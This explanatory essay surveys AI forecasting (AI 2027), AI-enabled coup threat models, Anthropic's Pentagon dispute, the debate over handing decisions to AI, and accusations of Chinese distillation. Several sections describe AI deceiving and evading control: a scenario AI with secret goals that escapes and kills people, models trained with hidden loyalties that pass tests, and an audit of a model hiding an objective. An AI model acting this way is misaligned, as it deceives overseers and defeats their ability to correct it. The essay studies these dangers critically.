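The percentages are only an illustration, and the steps would affect one another. For example, a theft would make leaders less willing to pause. If the first step has a 70 percent chance and each later one has a 90 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 46 percent chance. Sceptics can also misuse the calculation, since almost anything looks unlikely if someone divides it into enough steps and underestimates each one.

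The calculation also covers only one route to disaster. An AI could take over without any theft, and leaving the theft out of the calculation raises the chance from 17 to 24 percent. The conjunction fallacy is therefore a good reason to doubt the plot of *AI 2027*, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI could escape control.

AI 2027 depicts one of many possible futures, as Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that claims about the future are often too vague to test, whereas concrete predictions let people evaluate years later who was right. Writing out a complete path also made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed. They invited others to publish rival scenarios and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best. A defender writing in the newsletter Interconnects calls the scenario "quite aggressive, but plausible", which is close to how Kokotajlo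 and colleagues describe it.

Many readers missed these qualifications, as could have been expected with a single year in the title. When the scenario came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. In November 2025 they added a note to the website explaining this.

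Their reply is also more convincing for the early chapters than for the later ones, because anyone can check a predicted test score or a company's revenue. But in the race ending, the AI behaves so well that most people think the problem of controlling it has been solved, until it kills them. A period without warning signs would fit that story and a world with safe AI equally well.

### What the critics say

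Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, wrote the review for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Lindsay argues that the curves in *AI 2027* look scientific but rest on dubious assumptions. In Lindsay's view, this "illusion of precision" helps people who profit from alarm: AI companies get investment, and defence contractors can sell weapons by pointing to a possible Chinese victory.

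The suspicion is reasonable for Aschenbrenner, who went on to start an investment fund named after his essay. It is less convincing for *AI 2027*, whose authors want the industry to slow down. Lindsay also puts the chance of AGI in 2027, or even 2041, at approximately zero, arguing that computers don't care about anything and so cannot supply human judgement. That is a philosophical claim about what computers are. It doesn't show which research tasks they will fail at, and an AI could speed up AI research without caring about it.

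Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a case that is easier to test in *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month as *AI 2027*. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting people to use the products. Hospitals, companies and governments change slowly even when technology improves quickly, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They also oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because that would concentrate power.

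This is a strong objection to the later chapters of *AI 2027*, in which robot factories spread across the world within two years. It is weaker against the part where AI speeds up AI research, because that happens inside a company eager to use its own product. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether progress inside a lab can continue for long without slow experiments or experience of the outside world.

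Other critics worry more about the effects of such stories than about their accuracy. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". O'Sullivan argues that it justifies huge investments, diverts attention from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under constant automated surveillance, and lets each company defend its speed by pointing to careless rivals. OpenBrain's executives in *AI 2027* reason this way about rivals, so O'Sullivan and *AI 2027* largely agree about the executives, but they disagree about whether the superintelligence is real.

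Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold but poorly supported claims and little discussion of infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. They collected the papers in September 2024, before the publication of *AI 2027*, which does cover chips, contracts and committee votes. But they also argue that nobody can prove or disprove futures of this kind, only judge how plausible they are, and this still applies to everything in *AI 2027* after the committee's vote.

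### How the forecasts have fared

A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum graded Aschenbrenner's main predictions in mid-2026. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* rates three as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that freely downloadable models would fade. That error matters for the argument about theft, because security at American labs protects a smaller lead if anyone can download a model only a few months behind.

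*AI 2027* contains more numbers to check. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the story. By July they had raised this to about 75 percent. They had predicted that by mid-2025 a model would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but the best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. They also admitted an error in one of their graphs, which made the predicted growth in the length of coding tasks look faster than their model implied.

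Forecasters rarely grade themselves so openly, but the 65 percent is an average of widely varying results. A review in the newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's boost to software research was, by the forecasters' own estimate, only 17 percent of what they had predicted. Test scores and data-centre construction accounted for most of the 65 percent. The shortfall in software research was the most important miss, because the plot depends on AI speeding up AI research. One of the authors replied that the leading labs' revenue had since risen above the forecast.

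The authors moved their dates both later and earlier. By early 2026 Kokotajlo expected AI to fully automate coding in late 2029, but in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) he moved this to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter forecasts.

Less than three months later, they changed their forecasts sharply. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the increase. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the speedup five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In even the most aggressive of their August forecasts, the chance of such a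 speedup by November was less than 4 percent.

All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Once one exists, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The *AI 2027* story reaches this stage in August 2027. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that before 2028 AI will be able to do all white-collar work.

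The new forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. The details come from *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR measured progress with Anthropic's internal index of test results and found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about the tests' difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR called the 80 percent figure a guess, and the public version of its report omits the evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing power as the cause. The forecasters also used several other methods. Most pointed to 2027, but one based on employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028.

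Even so, the technical half of *AI 2027* looks much better than it did in February. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that the public, AI experts and forecasters with excellent records had all expected slower progress. Company leaders were the main group that expected too much, and they overestimated only slightly. So far, critics who dismissed short timelines as hype have been less accurate than the people they criticised.

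The political predictions have been less accurate. In the story, China begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, but there is no public sign that it has done so. *AI 2027* also has one American company far ahead of the rest, whereas in reality several are close together. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) rewrites the plot with two strong American competitors only a month behind OpenBrain. That change weakens any plan that relies on one committee to stop one dangerous model. The theft of model weights and the AI with secret goals come in 2027 in the story, and faster progress doesn't make either of them certain.

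The authors have since moved from prediction to advocacy. In July 2026 they published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo described to Rodriguez and Cox as a proposal and not a prediction. It would spread the development of superintelligence over roughly a decade. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In November the authors called for a pause or a much slower pace, partly because of the risk of theft. They argued that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the weights. Aschenbrenner had used the same danger to argue for a national project to reach superintelligence first.

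## Fear that the builders themselves will seize power

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, a committee of at most twenty people commands AIs that nobody outside it can overrule. That same month, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper about this kind of danger, through the research institute Forethought. They argue that once AI is more capable than people, a small group or even one person could use it to take over a country, including an established democracy. This differs from escape because the AI would obey its owners throughout, and from capture because the people who seize power would already control the AI. OpenAI's co-founders had the same fear in 2017, when they warned Musk that he could become a dictator.

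Rulers need soldiers to hold buildings, officials to collect taxes and technicians to keep the power on, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn others. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. The argument is that if AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and technicians, a ruler could replace anyone who refused.

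Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If AI does the work of 95 of them, the chance that the remaining five all agree is 77 percent. Real soldiers don't decide independently, because they watch each other, but copies of one AI model are even less independent. Who trains the model therefore matters a great deal. If one copy would obey an illegal order, the other 100,000 in an army probably would too, and if one would refuse, the plotter might lose the whole army at once.

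### Three routes to a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. In the first, a head of state or a general replaces human staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader. This might look like ordinary military discipline. For example, a fleet of drones that obeys the president would raise few questions until the president ordered it to surround the legislature. They propose building government and military AI that follows the law and refuses to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. They also say governments should divide control of such systems among several people.

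The second route is a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company, or a few engineers, could train a model to secretly serve them while behaving normally in every test. The company might then sell the model to the army. AI models increasingly help to build their successors, so one model could pass the loyalty on to the next. The safeguards are audits of models and their training, and security that stops insiders from tampering with that training. Governments should also buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupted model cannot control them all.

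The third route, exclusive access, does not require the model to be disloyal. A few people in a company or government might have AI far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking, persuasion and strategy, and use it to gain power step by step. To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues want companies to share their strongest systems with several other groups, disclose what the systems can do, and restrict and monitor how their own staff use them.

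Many of these safeguards depend on the people they are supposed to restrain. A company's managers would commission the audits, and a president's officials would write the rules for military AI. The authors therefore want governments to oversee companies, and companies to build systems that government leaders cannot misuse. That could work if the two remain independent, but it would fail if they plotted together.

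*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), a podcast interview about the paper, begins with how people stage coups without AI. That is the right comparison, since nobody has yet carried out a coup of the kind the paper describes. The case for taking the threat seriously rests on reasoning about what future systems could do, as does the case for the later chapters of *AI 2027*.

### Amodei's list of suspects

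Dario Amodei, the head of the frontier lab Anthropic, made a similar argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Amodei writes that today's autocracies can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will allow, and that AI would remove this limit. He worries most about four tools: swarms of armed drones, surveillance that could list everyone who disagrees with a government, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and an AI strategist that he calls a "virtual Bismarck".

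Amodei then ranks those who might misuse these tools. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second. They have legal safeguards against turning the army on their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around those safeguards. Undemocratic countries that host large data centres come third, because they could seize the centres. AI companies come fourth, which Amodei admits is "somewhat awkward" for him to say.

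AI companies have the data centres, the best models and the most expertise, and some have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. Amodei thinks the main things they lack are the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. Much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or at least very suspicious. But they could use their products to "brainwash" their customers, and he wants the public to watch for this.

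The ranking suits Anthropic fairly well, because it puts AI companies last and supports the limits on chip exports that Amodei has long wanted. Davidson and colleagues assign companies a larger role, since hidden loyalties would most easily begin inside a lab. Part of the difference is that Amodei weighs existing political power and a history of repression, which companies mostly lack. A company that built superintelligence first might need less of either to seize power.

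Amodei supports arming democracies with AI, but not in ways that "would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He entirely rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He is less absolute about autonomous weapons, because democracies may need them for defence. His main fear about these weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" could let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He also suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

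A later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes some of this as law. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to courts and legislatures as well as commanders, and a court or legal panel might control an off switch. Governments could not use these weapons against their own people. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have access to AI at least as good as the government's. Amodei also compares AI companies to the East India Company, which took on some of the powers of a state. He writes that neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted with full control of AI.

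### Anthropic and the Pentagon

When the first essay appeared, Anthropic was already negotiating with the Pentagon over two of the same limits. It had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but the company wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until Friday to agree. Fortune (2026) reported that officials threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract, designate the company a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to gain more control over its products without its consent. According to the Dallas Express, the supply chain risk designation usually applies to firms from hostile countries. Amodei called it "inherently contradictory" to label Anthropic a security threat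 while treating its AI as vital to defence.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. He objected to letting any company "dictate the terms" of military decisions. Amodei replied that frontier AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. More than 100 Google workers asked their company for similar limits, according to another report in Fortune (2026). According to that report's headline, the Pentagon had called Amodei a liar with a "God complex".

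Anthropic did not give in, and on Friday Hegseth ordered the designation. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months. In a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

The company sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations. A federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful in August. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the Pentagon had enough grounds to consider Claude's continued use in its systems a national security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court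 upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and said it was considering further review.

Parnell's assurance about surveillance is weaker than it sounds. In his later essay, Amodei points out that American agencies can lawfully buy data that people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk. A promise to use AI only for lawful purposes would therefore allow much of what most people would call mass surveillance. AI makes this more worrying because it could sort through records that staff would not have time to read.

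The Pentagon's stronger argument was about who should decide how the military uses AI, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Through limits in its contract and safeguards built into Claude, a private company had some say in what the military's AI would do. Davidson and colleagues want AI that refuses to help with a coup, but whoever trains the AI has to decide which orders it refuses. Anthropic's limits were at least public, unlike a hidden loyalty, and the Pentagon could buy from someone else. Davidson and colleagues also recommend using several suppliers.

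The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders meant what they said about these limits. They risked a large contract and all of their federal business, although a public stand can also attract customers and staff. The dispute is weaker evidence that they acted out of fear of a coup. Amodei's public argument about weapons was mostly that they might malfunction, not that they might obey a tyrant. The same month, he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first.

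### The quarrel over handing decisions to AI

In November, suspicion shifted to the possibility that AI companies would hand power to their machines rather than seize it themselves. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios on the 25th, reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Sources familiar with internal discussions said some employees believed that people would do so, and in many cases should. Their reasoning, which resembles the case for self-driving cars, is that if AI becomes demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide would cause avoidable deaths.

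Rivals objected without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Elon Musk, more fatalistic, repeated his view that superintelligence would leave humans "like pet Labradors", although he has backed brain implants to help people keep up. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, a possible presidential candidate, said God had given dominion over the Earth to people, "not to robots, not to agents".

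Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had been arguing for weeks that the AI industry shared a "silent consensus" that machines would take over the running of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports him explaining that people in the industry agree this is inevitable, not that it is good. Ball published the lecture on OpenAI's website as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own. An employee of a large AI lab described a very similar attitude to Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*. He said that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option after superintelligence and that it was better than everyone dying.

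Mills also quoted Amodei's earlier remarks. In a February interview, Amodei said that people would want to let AI decide where lives and safety were at stake. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward. He also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An old Anthropic slide that emerged in litigation described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

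Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026), he wrote that handing government to AI was "a terrible idea", but he had mixed views on letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He thought companies might need to limit how independently AI builds the next generation of AI. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

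Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its story. Castro (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman had also called a gradual handover "a terrible idea", so the two men's stated positions were close.

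Some critics did not accept the denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) observes that Amodei did not address his previous remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit.

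Most of the remarks that Mills quoted are compatible with Amodei's denial, because someone can want AI to land planes without wanting it to make laws. Amodei's comment about the economy is harder to reconcile, since deciding who gets what is a large part of politics, but he offered it as one possibility among others. His distinction between doing tasks and governing is hard to apply because many decisions are both. An AI that completes the task of choosing which patients get a scarce organ also decides whose life counts for more. If officials delegated thousands of such decisions because the AI made each one better than they did, they could lose control of policy without anyone voting to give it up.

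Both sides had a financial reason to exaggerate their differences. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time a week earlier, and its competitors had an interest in making it look like the company that wanted machines to rule. On 30 November Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they favoured limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A statement of principle is easy to make, and this one would answer Amodei's charge of sloganeering only if OpenAI trained its models accordingly.

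Builders could gain power through a handover to AI as well as through a coup, even though they would seem to be giving power up. The company that built the AI would have chosen the AI's values and might still be able to change them. If the company's leaders persuaded a government to depend on their AI, they could gain a great deal of power without breaking any law.

### Tools, institutions and legitimacy

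Sceptics can reply that coups have always depended more on people's cooperation than on tools. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that plotters succeed by making their victory look inevitable, so that other officers go along with them. By that account, a company with a brilliant AI would still need judges, banks, soldiers and foreign governments to treat its orders as binding. Amodei partly accepts this when he says that companies lack a state's legitimacy.

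The objection is strong against the idea of a chief executive taking over a country from a data centre, but much weaker against a president or prime minister who already has legitimacy and wants to keep power after losing an election or a court case. Such a leader would need officials and soldiers to cooperate, and loyal AI would remove the obstacle of their refusal. Amodei also suggests that surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country without a clear moment when people could see what was happening and resist.

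Armies and civil services still consist mostly of people, and Amodei notes that even the drones in Ukraine are not yet fully autonomous. Until machines can physically hold a capital city, institutions will probably remain a better defence than the coup paper implies. The danger from skilled hacking and persuasion could arrive sooner, because neither requires robots.

Critics also say that companies warning of concentrated power are concentrating it themselves. Quartz wrote that Amodei had delivered his January warning "from a podium built out of venture capital". In his defence, Amodei argues that AI companies, including his own, need close scrutiny and that ordinary corporate governance is not enough. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. The company also supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI companies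 to be more open about safety.

Anthropic set up the trust itself, so outsiders have less reason to rely on it than on a law. Amodei now proposes that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. His wish for that protection is understandable given how the Pentagon treated his company. Another common reply is that someone less careful would build the technology if Anthropic did not. That deserves the same suspicion as when OpenAI's founders said it about Google. None of this makes the warning false, and a company that kept quiet about the danger would be no less powerful.

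### When keeping a model secret makes its owners stronger

Secrecy that protects a model from thieves also makes it easier for the people who still have access to misuse it unnoticed. The problem is worst for models that seem too dangerous to release. Castro cites an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether some of their internal models could be released safely at all. Keeping such a model inside the company protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, but also gives the company the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

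Audits face the same difficulty. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its weights or training data, failed. One experiment can't establish how much access auditors need, but this one suggests that finding a hidden loyalty may require access to the same files a spy would want to steal.

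Other remedies have similar drawbacks. Sharing a powerful model with several organisations gives thieves more places to steal it from. Altman and Brockman still argue that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, but it also speeds up the race. Giving a government more power over the labs would restrain their owners but also strengthen whoever runs the government. Amodei acknowledges in his January essay that guarding against one of these dangers can conflict with guarding against another.

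The fear of a coup and the fear of escape support some of the same measures. Someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with weapons and remove many of the people who could check its behaviour. That would give an AI with goals of its own an excellent opportunity to pursue them. Keeping humans in positions where they can refuse an order therefore guards against both dangers.

Companies could also reduce the conflict between secrecy and oversight by letting inspectors see how a model is used without letting them copy its weights. Inspectors could read records of who used the model, for which tasks, and with how much computing power. Auditors who need the weights could work on the company's premises, on computers with no outside connection. Some risk of theft would remain, and inspectors would need legal power to act on what they found. The Pentagon dispute suggests that this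 power should not belong to the executive branch alone.

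## Accusations that Chinese companies copy American models

A rival can learn a lot from an AI model without access to its weights by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. American companies and officials accuse Chinese labs of doing this on a huge scale. People who fear that rivals will seize AI power now cite this more than any other real case.

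### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at repairing software. Its engineers collect 100,000 faulty programs and send each one to a stronger model, the teacher, asking it to repair the program and explain every step. They run the repaired programs and discard those that still fail, which leaves perhaps 70,000. Then they train their own model, the student, to predict each saved answer piece by piece. The student then tends to approach new faults much as the teacher would, although the engineers have learned nothing about how the teacher works inside.

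The original distillation method, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, lets a student model learn more from each example. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher model might give Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 8 percent and Melbourne 2 percent. A student trained to match all three numbers learns the answer and how plausible the wrong answers are. Customers of a commercial model usually see only "Canberra", so *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the newsletter Interconnects, says the original method is impossible with such models and that distillation today mostly means generating training data. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter, builds open models in the United States and uses the technique himself.

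A distiller can also have the teacher grade the student's work or write practice tasks for it. In each case, the student picks up skills and habits that show in the teacher's answers, but only in the areas the distiller asks about. For example, Chinese models sometimes say they are Claude, Anthropic's model. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert (2026) attributes this to distillation.

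Distillation does not transfer the teacher's weights, its code or the methods used to train it. The distiller still needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train it. A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model at once and can run it indefinitely, whereas a distiller has to keep querying a service the owner runs, so the owner can watch for suspicious traffic and cut it off.

### The accusations

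In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost roughly $6 million to train. Many Americans called it a Sputnik moment. One explanation was that Chinese engineers had found a much cheaper way to build AI. David Sacks offered another, saying there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024.

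OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out. In a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China on 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work and of using new, disguised methods to get past OpenAI's defences (Taipei Times, 2026).

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave far more detail. Anthropic, which doesn't sell Claude in China, said that three Chinese labs had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000, or about 1 percent of the total. That averages about 700 exchanges per account, few enough that individual accounts might not stand out. The labs went through resellers that run large networks of accounts and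 replace any account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers.

Anthropic said it identified the labs from internet addresses, payment methods and other account data, and traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. It said it detected MiniMax's copying while it was still under way, and that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If the account is accurate, this was an organised effort. Anthropic described its evidence but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check much of it.

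The White House took up the accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing foreign groups based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. He named no companies (Defense One, 2026). He promised that the administration would share information with American labs and explore ways to punish those responsible. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other countries about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The memo came three weeks before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi, and *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026) pointed out that the accusation could complicate the visit.

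In a June memorandum, the president told senior officials, including Hegseth and the head of the NSA, to work with companies to keep advanced models from being stolen or copied (Government Executive, 2026). In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

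The strongest official accusation came in September, in a joint cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). CISA is the agency responsible for defending civilian networks. The agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three labs that Anthropic had accused. They said that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it, but they did not say that Beijing had ordered it.

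Some of the dates in the warning also seem to conflict. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. But R1 was already available in January 2025, while OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but both American models still came out after the period they give. This is a reason not to treat every claim in the warning as established.

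China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson said that distillation is a neutral and common technique, that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that Washington wants a monopoly on computing power. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies on this pretext. The foreign ministry called the accusations smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). The Commerce Ministry's statement defended distillation in general but did not address false accounts, the most serious part of Anthropic's complaint.

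Until November 2026, almost all the public evidence came from the accusers. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) then reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found Chinese organisations using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways to train their own. Chinese developers wrote many of these documents for their own purposes, so they are better evidence that the practice is real and widespread than another American statement would be.

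### What 16 million exchanges could buy

Lambert has made the most careful public estimate of how much data the companies collected. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected between 150 and 400 billion. Lambert's own team trained its Olmo 3 model on about 20 billion tokens of worked examples, so that total could be up to twenty times as large. He thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model. On the same assumption, DeepSeek collected less than 4 billion tokens, which Lambert expected to have a negligible effect on its next model.

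The quantity of data is only a rough guide, because worked examples are just one stage of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The model has to produce those attempts itself, which takes most of the computing power. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at Zyphra, another American lab, who also distils, says that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning. Lambert says the strongest model is often not the best teacher. He thinks distillation helps most when a lab enters a new area, such as advanced physics, and that its overall importance is shrinking.

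The three agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, whereas Lambert had written in August that Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on K3. The agencies may have intelligence that he lacks, but they do not report how much distillation improved any model.

Anthropic's new defences offer a rough test of whether Chinese labs depend on Claude's reasoning, since labs that do should have slowed down. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the company said in October it had cut the amount of this reasoning that distillers could extract by 90 to 99 percent. In late November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI had missed the planned release of its next flagship model,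 partly because of such safeguards.

That is the best evidence so far against Lambert's view, although it comes from one unnamed person and concerns one company. Z.AI also released a smaller model the same week and says it matches models about three times its size. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, a post in the newsletter Interconnected, predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, worse for independent labs than for large companies with their own data. A delay of a few months would fit that prediction. Distillation probably helps Chinese labs follow closely at low cost, but it doesn't by itself explain why they are good.

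### Are the accusers in a position to complain?

Almost everyone in the industry distils. Companies distil their own large models to make cheaper ones, and they also distil other companies' models. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk at trial whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, he answered "Partly" and said that AI companies generally do this to each other. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese ones. American labs' terms of service have long forbidden customers to distil the labs' models into competing ones, but the labs had rarely enforced those terms.

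This is a good reply to anyone who calls distillation itself theft, but it doesn't excuse setting up thousands of false accounts to get around a ban. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) makes a similar legal distinction. Copyright doesn't protect text that an AI wrote without much human help, and a company can hardly claim that the answers it sells to anyone with an account are trade secrets. Merely breaking a company's terms is not generally a crime. But using a false identity to get back in after being cut off might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking law that followed *WarGames*.

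Critics also point out that Anthropic supports strict limits on chip exports, and that its accusation supports the case for them. Chinese progress had made the limits look useless. Anthropic replied that this progress depended in significant part on capabilities taken from American models, and that taking them at scale requires advanced chips. The second claim is weaker. Lambert thinks Chinese labs distil partly because they are short of chips, since getting into a banned service is easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. If he is right, tighter limits could encourage more distillation. Anthropic clearly has an interest in the matter, but it had supported export limits for years before it made the accusation, and it says its defences cost it revenue.

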